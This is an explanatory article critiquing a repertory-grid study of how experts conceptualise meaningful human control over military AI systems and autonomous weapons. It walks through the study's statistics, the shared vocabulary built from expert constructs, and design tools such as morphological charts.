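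After naming their constructs, the experts rated all eight cases on each of them and on moral permissibility, a construct the researchers supplied. Each interview ended with about 20 minutes of open questions about the moral ratings, any missing cases and the interview itself. The experts produced 156 constructs, an average of 13 each, and 156 × 8 = 1,248 ratings. This total apparently excludes the moral ratings, which would add 12 × 8 = 96.

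### Reading one expert's grid

The paper by van Diggelen and colleagues prints the first seven rows of one expert's grid. Three of them are enough to show how a grid works and how easily somebody can misread it:

| Construct (pole at 1 to pole at 5) | Car | Reaper | Anti-radar drone | Face-hunting drone | Language-model robot | Robot teammate | Cyber-attack agent | Cognitive-warfare agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
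| Control moment (continuous to prior) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Moral permissibility (high to low) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness (high to low) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The first row covers when people control each system. They control a car or a Reaper continuously, but both small drones and the computer virus only before release. In this expert's view, the three systems that take instructions or make agreements fall in the middle.

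The paper is inconsistent about which column belongs to which drone. The anti-personnel drone is case 3 in the explanation of the grid, but case 4 in the list of cases and the results. The table above follows the list. The numbering doesn't affect the first row, where both drones have a 5. In the second row, the expert found attacking a radar fairly permissible (2) and hunting a person by face morally wrong (5), and the other numbering would reverse these ratings.

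In the third row, the expert rated situation awareness lowest for the car, the Reaper and the virus, and highest for the drone that nobody can contact. This looks odd, because situation awareness usually means an accurate understanding of what is happening around the machine now, and a Reaper crew watching live video ought to have plenty of it. The ratings make more sense if the expert meant the machine's awareness, since an ordinary car perceives very little and a drone that recognises faces has to perceive a good deal. An analyst who had only the label would probably have assumed it meant the operator's awareness. The ratings give a second clue to what the expert meant, which is a good reason to ask for them on all eight cases, not only the three that prompted the construct.

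### How the set-up shapes the answers

According to EduTech Wiki, the technique brings out people's perceptions without interference or bias from the researcher. That is most plausible when participants choose both the cases and the constructs. In the 2025 study the researchers chose the cases, and people can only name differences between the cases in front of them. None of the eight cases is a supervised missile defence system such as Iron Dome, and none divides the choice of site and object between crew and software, as apparently happened at Zaporizhzhia. An expert might still think of these arrangements, but no set of three cases would prompt them to. The interviewers asked whether any cases were missing, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

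The researchers drew the cases from their experience in NATO working groups and from their earlier research, including van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, which had already proposed five patterns of human control. Researchers who pick cases to represent distinctions they already believe in may well find those same distinctions in the interviews. Using several sets of cases, each chosen by different people, would show how much the choice of cases affects the results.

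Selecting cases at random might not be better, because a few well-chosen cases can be as useful as many random ones. Gaines and Shaw describe a test in which a program had to learn to classify cases perfectly from a grid. It needed 6 typical cases, 18 carefully selected ones or 90 random ones. But Gaines and Shaw could recognise typical cases because they worked with an existing dataset and knew the right answers. With human control, the experts disagree about, among other things, which cases are typical.

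Two of the cases don't exist. The face-hunting drone comes from the film *Slaughterbots*, and the experts were introduced to the robot teammate through a clip from *Terminator*, in which Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot cooperates with a child. EduTech Wiki advises using grids with people who have practical experience of the subject, and nobody has experience of these machines. Hertzum and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of software by having all 48 participants pick six programs they had used. However, a study limited to familiar weapons would be of little use to designers of new ones. The film clips still bring in a particular character and plot, which may have influenced the expert in the sample grid, who rated the friendly robot as permissible as a car.

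The car has the opposite advantage and drawback. Most people know how it feels to lose control of a car in heavy rain, and roads and driving licences are examples of control outside the machine. But including the car led some experts to draw the contrast "military versus civilian", which is of little help to someone already designing a weapon.

The descriptions may also have suggested some of the contrasts that experts named. The anti-radar drone's description calls it a "fire&forget weapon", and the car's mentions training. Experts later named contrasts such as "continuous control versus set and forget" and "limited versus much training needed". They might have done so anyway, since the cases do differ in these ways. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't report checking for this effect. Hertzum and colleagues checked for a similar one and found that only 5% of constructs reused the labels under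 which participants had picked their programs, such as "fun" or "frustrating".

The results depend as much on the choice of experts as on the choice of cases. The researchers name law among the fields involved in the debate, but their list of participants includes no lawyer. A lawyer might have separated the cases by whether an attacker can cancel a strike when civilians appear, or by whether a court could hold somebody to account. Only one participant represented the military, so the coverage of soldiers' practical concerns depended heavily on what that person mentioned. Grid studies often have about a dozen participants or fewer because each interview takes so long, but twelve people may not represent their professions.

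A grid interview is also tiring. With 13 constructs of their own and the supplied one, average participants gave 14 × 8 = 112 ratings, and the longest grid, with 25 rows, contained 200. Participants thought up the constructs and rated them within the same hour, and the rating came at the end, when they may have forgotten exactly what an early label meant. Hertzum and colleagues instead had participants rate all the programs on each construct before seeing the next three, and stopped an interview once two successive sets of three had produced no new constructs. Their participants gave 13.8 constructs on average, close to the 13 in the weapons study, but individuals ranged from 3 to 20.

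It is hard to say whether 13 constructs are enough. Eight cases can form 56 different sets of three, far more than anyone could discuss in an hour. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite research which found that 7 to 10 sets are usually sufficient. According to the George Kelly Society, new information starts to level off at roughly 15 to 20 constructs and a similar number of cases. Kelly thought that 25 or 30 constructs might suffice, in a passage quoted in *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)*. The last two figures concern how people see their acquaintances, and most people have more to say about acquaintances than about loitering munitions. Still, an expert who stops after ten constructs may be tired rather than out of ideas. Participants told the interviewers that they generally found the process engaging, which suggests they were motivated but doesn't show that their last ratings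 were as careful as their first.

### Which systems the experts considered wrong

Moral permissibility was the only construct on which all twelve experts rated the cases, so only these ratings can be compared directly, without judging whether two labels mean the same thing. On average, the experts considered the cognitive-warfare agent, which kills nobody directly, the most morally wrong, closely followed by the face-hunting drone, which is designed to shoot people in the head. However, individual experts' ratings varied widely.

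Most of the experts objected that the cognitive-warfare agent targets large numbers of citizens, has highly unpredictable effects and interferes with how people think. One of them said, "You cannot mess with someone's brain!"

The experts disagreed more about the two fire-and-forget drones. Some thought it highly immoral to use the face-hunting drone because its facial recognition was too unreliable. Others saw no fundamental difference between it and the anti-radar drone, which could mean they accepted both or rejected both. The case description doesn't give an error rate for the facial recognition, so the experts had to assume one.

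Much of the disagreement may come from missing information. Participants said they often needed to know more before they could judge a system, such as how its algorithm had been tested and the exact conditions of its use. One expert may picture the anti-radar drone over an empty desert, another over a crowded town. They could rate it 2 and 5 even if they agreed completely about both situations. Ratings of the machine alone therefore can't separate moral disagreement from different guesses about the facts. A follow-up study could do so by asking the experts to rate each weapon again in two or three specified settings.

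Van Diggelen and colleagues advise caution when looking for constructs that predict the moral ratings, because each grid has only eight cases and a correlation does not establish a cause. An analyst might, for instance, want to find out whether experts object to weapons that people control only before launch. In the sample grid, the correlation between prior control and moral wrongness is about 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing one case, the face-hunting drone, lowers it to about 0.30. Another row, "moral sensitivity", has a much stronger correlation with wrongness, about 0.82, but the expert may have made nearly the same judgment twice under two names.

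The experts' reasons are more useful to a designer than these correlations because each points to something the designer could change. Someone who objects to unreliable facial recognition might accept a drone with a sufficiently low error rate, or might have to give another reason for rejecting it. The experts disagreed about the language-model robot and the robot teammate. Some found them more permissible because teamwork keeps people closely involved in decisions. Others worried that users could give these robots very broad instructions, which might hide the immorality of what the robots did. A robot that had to restate a vague order as a specific plan and wait for approval might satisfy both groups, although the interviews did not test this.

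## Turning individual answers into a shared vocabulary

The twelve grids contain 156 constructs, which is too many for a design map. Some of them are the same contrast in different words, while others share a word but not a meaning. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Constructions through the Web*, distinguish four possibilities:

| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same term | Consensus | Conflict |
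| Different terms | Correspondence | Contrast |

If one expert writes "set and forget" and another writes "prior control" for the same contrast, their constructs correspond. If both write "situation awareness", but one means the operator's and the other the machine's, their constructs conflict, and the experts may never notice. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, also warn that the people who use an expert system are even less likely to share terms with the experts who produced it. The users of a design map are engineers and commanders who took no part in the interviews. A useful vocabulary therefore has to merge the corresponding constructs and make the conflicts explicit.

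### A map of the cases

Van Diggelen and colleagues began with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a large table of numbers in a few dimensions. Two rows of the sample grid show how it works. The expert rated the eight cases on when people control them (1 for continuously, 5 for beforehand) and on task load (1 for high, 5 for low). The Reaper scored 1 on both, while the two fire-and-forget drones and the computer virus scored 5 on both.

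Plotted on graph paper with one construct along each axis, the eight cases form a long, narrow cloud that runs from the Reaper in one corner to the drones and the virus in the other. The analysis moves the origin to the middle of the cloud and turns the axes until one captures as much as possible of the variance, which measures how widely the points are spread around their centre. *PCA-Plus*, a paper on genetic data, compares such a cloud to a cigar, with the new axis along its length. That axis is the first component, and a second one at right angles to it captures the remaining variance. Here the first component explains about 93% of the variance, so a single number per case would preserve nearly all the information in the two ratings.

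The full analysis does the same with 156 constructs, treating each as a dimension. Each component lies at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as it can. Van Diggelen and colleagues found seven components, which explain 42, 28, 14, 7, 4, 3 and 2% of the variance. They plotted the cases on the first two, which together account for 70%.

The analysis could not have found more than seven components, because eight points always fit into seven dimensions, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a flat surface. *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components* states the general rule that the number of components can't exceed the rank of the centred data, meaning the number of independent directions in which the points differ. Seven components would therefore have explained 100% of any ratings, including random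 ones. The unequal percentages are more informative. Without any pattern in the ratings, each component would have explained closer to one-seventh of the variance, or 14%, so 42% and 28% suggest that the experts saw some of the same similarities.

On the plot, the language-model robot is close to the robot teammate, and the anti-radar drone is close to the face-hunting drone. The cyber-attack agent and the cognitive-warfare agent form a looser pair. The car and the Reaper do not belong to any cluster.

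The two drones unsurprisingly appear close together, because the interviewers had described the face-hunting drone as a variant of the other one. But the experts didn't simply repeat what they had heard, since the interviewers also likened the cognitive-warfare agent to the language-model system, and it still ended up nearer to the virus. The plot also places the two drones together even though the experts judged the face-hunting drone the second most immoral of the eight cases, so two weapons can evidently seem similar in how people control them and still raise different moral objections.

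The plot was a poor source of shared vocabulary. The labels of all 156 constructs are scattered across it, and labels near the same case don't necessarily mean the same thing. "Geopolitical", "non-predictable outcomes" and "high AI literacy needed" all lie near the cognitive-warfare agent because individual experts used them to describe it. The axes don't provide names either, because each is a weighted mixture of every construct. In the two-row example, the first component combines early control with a light workload, which go together in this expert's ratings. A designer who treated them as one variable would overlook the possibility of a weapon that people control before launch but that still keeps them busy afterwards.

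### Sorting the constructs by hand

The three researchers therefore grouped the constructs themselves. One proposed a grouping based on the labels, the ratings and what the experts said in the interviews. Another refined it, and they went through several rounds until they agreed. They call each group a common construct, and they chose its name and its two poles to stay close to the experts' own words.

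This procedure placed 111 of the 156 constructs in 17 common constructs. Another 26 were unique to one expert, such as "airborne versus land-based", "level of AI sophistication" and "established versus unknown doctrine". The researchers set aside the remaining 19 because they couldn't tell what the expert had meant and believed the expert had found a better term elsewhere in the interview. This is plausible, since people often refine an answer as they talk, but the 19 constructs are 12% of the total, compared with 4% of 661 constructs left over in the software study by Hertzum and colleagues.

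Hertzum and colleagues had two researchers who had not conducted any of the interviews sort the constructs into 51 categories and describe each in a sentence. In the weapons study, by contrast, all three researchers had interviewed experts. They could remember what a terse label had meant, but they also had more reason to see the distinctions they expected. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have grouped some constructs in ways the participants did not intend.

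Software can do the sorting instead. Hogan and Hornecker, in *Blending the repertory grid technique with focus groups*, asked twelve students to compare three devices that presented the same stream of astronomical data through touch, light or sound. The students produced 130 constructs. A program placed constructs with similar ratings next to each other, and the researchers accepted 13 clusters, each with at least four constructs that were more than 95% similar. Using software is quicker than sorting by hand and easier to repeat, but the program compares only ratings. With three devices, two unrelated constructs can easily receive the same three ratings.

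In a second study, Hogan and Hornecker had a different group of twelve students sort constructs through discussion. The students wrote down their own constructs and explained them aloud, and the researcher recorded a construct only if most of the group agreed to include it. Weapons experts could use the same method to decide whether "prior control" and "set and forget" are one idea or two. However, forceful speakers can dominate the discussion, and the group would probably vote down a contrast that only one person sees.

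The table below lists the 17 common constructs, with the number of times experts mentioned each one and a disagreement score, which is low when the experts rated the cases similarly. The second column gives the part of the socio-technical system to which the researchers assigned each construct. "Kinetic" is the military term for physical force, such as a blast.

| Common construct | Part of the system | One pole | Other pole | Mentions | Disagreement |
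|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Technology | Low | High | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Context | Non-kinetic | Kinetic | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Interaction | Continuous | Set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Technology | Virtual | Physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Human | Hard to develop | Easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | Interaction | In the loop | Out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
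| Military status | Organisation | Military | Civilian | 6 | 0.9 |
| Situation awareness | Human | Operator needs a lot | Operator needs little | 6 | 1.1 |
| Operator–system proximity | Interaction | Operator close by | Operator far away | 6 | 0.7 |
| Command abstraction | Interaction | Precise instructions | Open instructions | 6 | 1.0 |
| Lethality | Context | Does not kill | Kills | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Context | Insensitive | Sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
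| Training | Human | Little needed | Much needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Interaction | Part of a team | Not part of a team | 3 | 2.1 |
| Regulation | Organisation | Few rules | Many rules | 3 | 0.6 |
| Predictability of environment | Context | Predictable | Unpredictable | 2 | 0.7 |
| Abortability | Interaction | Crew can always abort | Very little time to abort | 2 | 0.6 |

The list is much closer to engineering than the philosophers' conditions are. A designer can set the abort window in seconds and decide whether an operator types a precise instruction or an open one. But the researchers used their judgment to draw the boundaries between the groups. High autonomy, a human out of the loop and set-and-forget control are closely related, and another team might have merged them or split autonomy into several kinds.

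Some parts of the socio-technical system received more mentions than others, although Van Diggelen and colleagues write that participants distributed their constructs evenly. Interaction accounts for 35 of the 111 mentions, technology for 27, context for 24, the human for 16 and the organisation for 9. Six of those nine only separate military systems from civilian ones. The experts had an explicit reminder of the organisation, yet the vocabulary contains almost nothing about who approves a mission or a software update.

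### Why the number of mentions is a poor guide

Autonomy and destructiveness are at the top of the table, but they aren't necessarily the most important variables. A mention shows only that somebody used the contrast to tell these particular cases apart. Two of the eight cases consist entirely of software, so "virtual versus physical" is an easy contrast to think of, and it received 11 mentions. Abortability received two, although the people near a target might care far more about whether the crew can call off the attack than about whether the system is physical.

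Repetition also inflates the counts, because some experts raised the same construct more than once in different words. Autonomy has 16 mentions, but no common construct came from all 12 experts, so at most 11 of them mentioned it and at least five of the mentions are repeats.

A construct entered the table as common only if at least two participants mentioned it, so a concern that only the one military participant raised would have been left out and counted among the 26 unique constructs. "Established versus unknown doctrine" may be an example, though the paper doesn't identify who said it. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* is more cautious about themes that came from brief discussions, noting that a shorter description does not make them less important.

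Some specialists in the method prefer to look for extreme ratings, arguing that a construct matters more to a person who rates mostly at the ends of its scale. This measure doesn't always agree with a count of constructs. In the software study, the largest category (work versus leisure, with 58 constructs) accounted for 5% of all extreme ratings, while a category with 44 constructs accounted for 8%. But extreme ratings may also mean only that the answer is obvious. In the sample grid from the weapons study, the only row with nothing but 1s and 5s is "physical versus virtual".

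### Measuring disagreement

The disagreement score takes all the constructs that the researchers placed in one group and asks how far apart their ratings of the same case are. The measure of distance is the standard deviation, which is 0 if all the ratings are equal and grows as they spread out. The score is the average over the eight cases:

disagreement = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 8

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the ratings for the first case, s₂ for the second, and so on. An invented example with three experts and only three weapons shows the calculation. The experts rate how hard it is to recall each weapon after launch, from 1 (easy) to 5 (impossible):

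| Weapon (invented) | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Missile | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Torpedo | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |

For the torpedo, the average rating is 3, and the three ratings differ from it by −1, 0 and 1. The squared differences add up to 2. Dividing this by 2, one less than the number of ratings, gives 1, whose square root is 1. The disagreement score is (0.58 + 0.58 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.72.

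Suppose Expert C had reversed the poles, so that 1 meant "impossible" and 5 meant "easy". C's opinions would be the same, but the ratings would become 4, 1 and 2, and the score would double to 1.46. Van Diggelen and colleagues found reversed poles in their data and corrected them before calculating the scores.

If the experts had picked every rating at random from the five options, the score would average about 1.4 for a large group of constructs, 1.3 for a group of three and 1.1 for a group of two. Trust, moral sensitivity and training all scored 1.4, so they show no more agreement than random ratings would. Each expert may have had a clear idea of what was hard to trust, but one expert's rating would hardly have helped anyone guess another's.

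Autonomy, at 1.3, is barely better. Experts drew this contrast most often, but they could not agree on how much autonomy a given system had. They may have meant different things by it, such as freedom from human commands or the ability to cope with surprises. Whatever the reason, members of a design team would interpret a requirement for "low autonomy" differently. Experts seem to have agreed much more on timing of control, at 0.7 from 12 constructs.

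Team membership has the highest score, 2.1, and it comes from only three constructs. Three ratings on this scale differ most when two are at one end and the third is at the other, as in 1, 1 and 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3. For the standard deviation to average 2.1 over eight cases, it must have been near that maximum almost every time. If the three constructs had received identical ratings for even one case, the average could not have exceeded 2.0. Their ratings therefore differed even for the robot teammate, which the interviewers had introduced as acting like a true teammate.

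The more likely explanation for this result seems to be that one construct's poles were reversed and never corrected. Its ratings would then oppose those of the other two constructs on every case that experts rated near an end of the scale. Real disagreement could also produce this result, for example if one expert asked whether the machine belongs to a team and another asked whether its operator does. But both should then have given the robot teammate about the same rating.

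The individual ratings could settle the question. Hertzum and colleagues measured the distance between two cases, which stays the same when the poles are reversed. An expert who rates a drone 1 and a robot 5 puts them four points apart, and so does an expert who reverses the poles and rates them 5 and 1. If the three constructs in the team-membership group agreed on these distances, the disagreement would be an error in the data. To protect participants' privacy, Van Diggelen and colleagues have not published the full ratings, but they invite requests for access.

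Abortability has a low score of 0.6, but only two constructs contribute to it. The standard deviation of two ratings is about 0.7 times the gap between them, so the two experts differed by a little less than one point on average. This is real agreement, but ratings from a third expert could easily raise the score.

The low scores in general also deserve some suspicion, because the researchers used the ratings when grouping the constructs. Constructs with similar ratings were more likely to be grouped together, and the score measures how similar the ratings within a group are. Some distinctions are also easy to apply. Experts hardly need a shared theory of control to agree that a car is physical and a virus is not, which probably explains much of embodiment's 0.6.

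Experts could agree on every rating and still disagree on the moral question, and so want to build different weapons. For example, two experts may both rate the anti-radar drone as impossible to abort. One may conclude that nobody should launch it where civilians could enter the area, while the other may think that careful planning before launch is enough control.

Van Diggelen and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group and repeated the component analysis on the 17 common constructs. The first two components explain 73.6% of the variance, about as much as before, but the plot is now readable because it has 17 labelled lines instead of 156. To see whether a construct separates two cases, a reader drops a perpendicular from each case to the construct's line and compares the points where the perpendiculars meet it. The Reaper and the cognitive-warfare agent are far apart on the line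 for embodiment and close together on the line for the operator's distance, presumably because people can direct both from far away. The plot is only a guide because it omits more than a quarter of the variance.

The averages can also mislead where experts disagree. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average 2.3, which looks like a mild opinion even though no expert holds one. Reversed poles also distort these averages, although they didn't affect the first plot because flipping a scale leaves the distances between cases unchanged. A designer should therefore read an average for team membership, trust or autonomy together with its disagreement score.

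### How much two experts have in common

The disagreement score compares experts who drew the same distinction. How many distinctions they share in the first place is a separate matter, and for that van Diggelen and colleagues used the Jaccard index. A help page for statistical software, mlr3measures' *jaccard*, traces it to Paul Jaccard's 1901 comparison of the plants in parts of the Alps and the Jura. For two sets A and B, the index is

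J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number of items in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Suppose that an engineer uses the constructs autonomy, embodiment, timing of control and training, while a philosopher uses autonomy, timing of control, trust, lethality and moral sensitivity. They share two constructs and use seven between them, so their index is 2/7, or about 0.29.

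For a larger group, the numerator counts only the constructs that every member used. No construct came from all twelve experts, so the numerator and the index are both 0. (The paper says the denominator is 0, which must be a slip. The denominator counts all the different constructs, at least 17 + 26 = 43 of them, and a zero there would leave the index undefined.) This version of the index is too strict to be of much use, since it excludes a construct that eleven experts share if the twelfth forgets to mention it.

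Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore calculated the index for every pair of experts and averaged the results. Twelve people form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and the average was 0.1755. Two experts with ten constructs each would have almost exactly this index if they shared three, because they would have 17 distinct constructs between them and 3/17 is about 0.176. Averaging over pairs is an established way to handle more than two sets, and the function documented in mlr3measures does it automatically, but the researchers knew of no other repertory grid study that had used it.

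That leaves nothing to compare the figure with. The interview asked for whatever contrasts came to mind, so even the same expert interviewed twice would probably not produce the same list, and the figure is not necessarily as low as it sounds. It also depends on how the researchers grouped the contrasts. If they had merged lethality with destructiveness, an expert who mentioned only one of them would have shared one more contrast with an expert who mentioned only the other. Narrower groups would have lowered the figure.

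Van Diggelen and colleagues attribute the messy debate to a lack of shared meaning across disciplines. The overall average can't test that, because it mixes pairs from the same field with pairs from different fields. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve, 15 share a field and 51 don't. Comparing the averages for these two groups would show whether people have more in common within their own field than outside it.

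Hertzum and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their ratings of software. The distance between two participants was about 5% smaller if both were developers or both were users than if they came from different groups, and nationality made no difference. If professions matter as little in the weapons debate, two engineers on the same design team may need the shared vocabulary nearly as much as an engineer and a lawyer do.

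## Building the design map and reading it

The 17 common constructs give a design team a vocabulary for its decisions but not an order for making them. Training and autonomy are both constructs, for example, but a team can't decide how much training a crew needs until it knows what the machine will do by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore sorted the constructs by where each requirement comes from, arranged them in layers, and drew lines between the layers to show dependencies.

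### Needs, choices and consequences

The robot lawnmower's map separated what the household needs from what the maker chooses. The map for human control adds a third layer, for what follows from those choices. A drone that hunts enemy radars can illustrate all three (the requirements in the table are invented):

| Type of requirement | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The problem, or the goals of the people with a stake in it | The enemy must not detect the drone before it attacks |
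| Design | The engineer's decision about how to build the solution | The drone picks its own target from a list of radar signatures |
| Derived | The consequences of the design choices | The crew must study the search area before launch, because nobody can correct the drone afterwards |

Derived requirements are the easiest to miss because people often don't state them at the start. For example, a ministry orders a drone that is hard to detect, an engineer removes the radio, and months later somebody notices that crews need much longer to prepare. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that a fully developed derived requirement may become a design principle. "Never launch a weapon you can't recall into an area you haven't studied" could start as a consequence of one design and end up as a rule for all of them.

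The researchers sorted the requirements by hand, and they acknowledge that some fit more than one type and that placing these was a judgment call. Destructiveness, for example, is part of the problem if a commander needs to destroy a bunker, but if the commander only needs to stop a truck, the engineer can choose between a large warhead and a small one.

The choice of type can also affect who gets to question a decision. Suppose the ministry's order asks for "an autonomous drone". Autonomy is then a functional requirement, and the engineers may feel they have to supply it. If the team instead treats autonomy as a design requirement, the ministry has to explain what it wants the autonomy for, and the engineers can propose other ways to achieve that purpose.

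The sorting produced six functional, six design and three derived requirements. The paper's text names only three of them, and the order in which it links them suggests that visibility is a functional requirement, system autonomy a design requirement and human situation awareness a derived one. The other twelve appear only in a diagram.

### From staying hidden to what the operator knows

The line from visibility to system autonomy reflects the use of radio. Anyone with the right receiver can locate a transmitter, which is how the anti-radar drone in the interviews finds its target. A crew that wants to hide its own drone must therefore limit the drone's transmissions, and so loses the live video. Software then has to make the decisions the crew would have based on that video, which increases the drone's autonomy.

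Engineers can resist this pressure towards autonomy in several ways. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates can also keep radio silence, and no software chooses its target. A drone can receive a recall command without transmitting anything, but the crew would have to send it without seeing the scene. A drone can also trail an optical fibre that carries video and commands without radio. A design team should first ask whether anything is left to decide after launch, and then whether radio is the only way to communicate with the weapon.

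The other dependency in the text runs from system autonomy to human situation awareness. Van Diggelen and colleagues reason that a highly autonomous system doesn't need its operator's involvement in real time, so the operator needs less awareness of the machine's current surroundings. This is hardly controversial as a description of what the machine needs to keep running, since an anti-radar drone will find its radar whether or not anyone is watching.

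But the line is less convincing if "needs" means what a person must know to make a moral decision well. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists situation awareness, along with time and information, among the conditions that designers should create for human decisions. It also distinguishes prior control, in which people decide before the moral problem occurs, from real-time control, in which they decide as it occurs or shortly before. A crew that relies on prior control can do without a live picture, but it needs more anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee the morally relevant situations that the machine may encounter after release. An engineer who took the line to mean that the crew needs to know less as autonomy increases could leave the crew with neither kind of awareness.

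Supervised weapons also fit the line poorly. Iron Dome is highly autonomous, yet its supervisor still needs an accurate picture of the sky in the few seconds when a veto can still work.

Even so, having the two lines on one page helps. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention human-factors specialists who regard situation awareness as crucial, while developers may not see why it matters to them. A developer who follows the lines can see that a decision about radio silence, which looks like a matter for the communications team, changes what the operator will know. The earlier paper *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* also starts from situation awareness. It argues that philosophy, law and artificial intelligence have dominated the study of human control, and that cognitive engineering and human factors could contribute more than they have so far.

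### Eight systems on parallel axes

Van Diggelen and colleagues considered the six design requirements the most relevant to engineers, so they compared the eight cases on them using a parallel coordinates plot. The plot sets six vertical axes side by side, one for each requirement, and draws each system as a line that crosses every axis at the height of its rating. This shows all six ratings at once, which an ordinary two-axis graph can't do.

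The researchers plotted averages across experts, but a single expert's ratings are enough to show how to read such a plot. Three rows of the sample grid give three posts, and each row of this table is one line:

| System | Control moment (1 continuous, 5 prior) | Task load (1 high, 5 low) | Context of use (1 narrow, 5 broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reaper | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Anti-radar drone | 5 | 5 | 2 |
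| Face-hunting drone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Language-model robot | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Robot teammate | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyber-attack agent | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cognitive-warfare agent | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The lines run nearly level between the first two axes, and none rises or falls by more than two points. No line goes from continuous control to a light workload, so a designer who wanted both would have no example to copy. Most of the lines cross between the second axis, workload, and the third, context of use. The Reaper's rises from 1 to 4 and the virus's drops from 5 to 1, while the face-hunting drone's stays at 5. In this expert's ratings, that drone is the only one of the eight systems that combines a light workload for its operator with a broad context of use.

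A wide spread on one post means the systems differ a lot on that variable. Here, context of use takes every value from 1 to 5. Van Diggelen and colleagues found substantial variation on their six axes and concluded that engineers have considerable freedom in how they design for human control. They also note that some of this variation was to be expected, because they had asked the experts for contrasts between the systems. The experts were therefore unlikely to name a variable on which all eight cases were alike.

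There are other reasons to read the plot cautiously. Two of the eight systems don't exist, so a line at the end of an axis doesn't prove that anyone can build such a system. The systems also have very different missions, so an engineer with a particular mission may have little choice on an axis where the eight vary widely. For example, the makers of a virus that has to spread through closed networks can't choose to control it as a driver controls a car. Finally, the plot shows only eight of the possible designs, which would number 5⁶ = 15,625 if each of the six variables had only five settings.

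Averaging distorts the spread too. If the experts had picked their ratings at random, the standard deviation across systems would be about 1.0 for an average of 2 ratings and about 0.35 for an average of 16. The vocabulary contains two abortability constructs and 16 autonomy constructs, so noise alone would make abortability look nearly three times as widely spread as autonomy, and an engineer might conclude that it offers more freedom. Printing the number of constructs under each axis would guard against this.

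The order of the axes also matters, because a reader can easily compare only adjacent axes. Six axes form 15 pairs, and any one order makes only five of those pairs adjacent, so showing every pair takes at least three plots with different orders.

### Listing the options

To make these variables usable for designers, van Diggelen and colleagues drew on two older tools, morphological charts and abstraction hierarchies. They describe their map as a simplified version inspired by both, and they don't discuss either tool in detail. Each tool contains something that the map leaves out.

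A morphological chart is a table of options. City, University of London's *Morphological Chart* describes a layout in which the first column lists a product's sub-functions and the cells beside each one list possible solutions. A designer picks one solution from each row to form a "concept variant". University of Cambridge's *Morphological charts* recommends the method for widening the search for solutions and for considering a product's overall architecture early.

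For the radar-hunting drone, a small invented chart might look like this:

| Sub-function | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact after launch | None | The drone receives a recall command but sends nothing | Two-way link with live video |
| Last moment to abort | At launch | 30 seconds before impact | 2 seconds before impact |
| Target instruction | One radar's signature | One type of radar | Any hostile radar |

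The chart contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible drone designs, but some are unworkable. Without contact after launch, nobody can abort 30 seconds before impact, and a link serves no purpose on a drone that nobody may abort after launch. This leaves five of the nine combinations of the first two rows, and therefore 5 × 3 = 15 workable designs. If the drone must not transmit, the two-way link is ruled out and 9 designs remain. If the commander then rejects "any hostile radar" as too open an instruction, 6 are left to compare in detail.

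EBSCO's *Morphological analysis (problem-solving)* describes this elimination as part of the method. The problem-solver removes unfeasible and undesirable combinations, then develops and tests the rest. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe no such step for their map. They name the poles of each construct, such as "precise instructions" and "open instructions", but the engineer has to supply the options in between and decide which combinations to discard.

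For larger charts, University of Arkansas' *Morphological Chart* suggests ranking the options in each row against the design criteria and keeping only the best two. With six variables and five options each, this cuts the number of combinations from 15,625 to 2⁶ = 64. But in a weapon, the best options from each row may not work together. For example, a two-second abort window may rank first in its row and still be worthless without a link. The Arkansas text's other strategy is to settle the most important group of rows before looking at the rest, which avoids some of this problem if the team can agree on which rows are most important.

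The proportions of a chart may affect how well people use it. Smith, Richardson and colleagues ran two experiments on this in *Concept Exploration Through Morphological Charts* (2012), which van Diggelen and colleagues cite for the method. Students designed a burrito folder or a pet feeder from charts, some with more functions and others with more solutions per function. Van Diggelen and colleagues report no comparable trial of the design map.

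### Linking purposes to parts

An abstraction hierarchy describes one system at several levels, from its purpose down to its parts. *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding* explains the version by Rasmussen with a bicycle, which the table repeats beside an invented version for the drone:

| Level | Bicycle | Radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Move around | Put an enemy radar out of action without harming civilians |
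| Abstract function | Turn the wheels | Attack only while the reasons for the attack still hold |
| Generalised function | Transmit motion to the wheels | Let the crew call off an attack |
| Physical function | Pedals and chain | Radio receiver and antenna |
| Physical form | Sizes of the sprockets | Size and range of the antenna |

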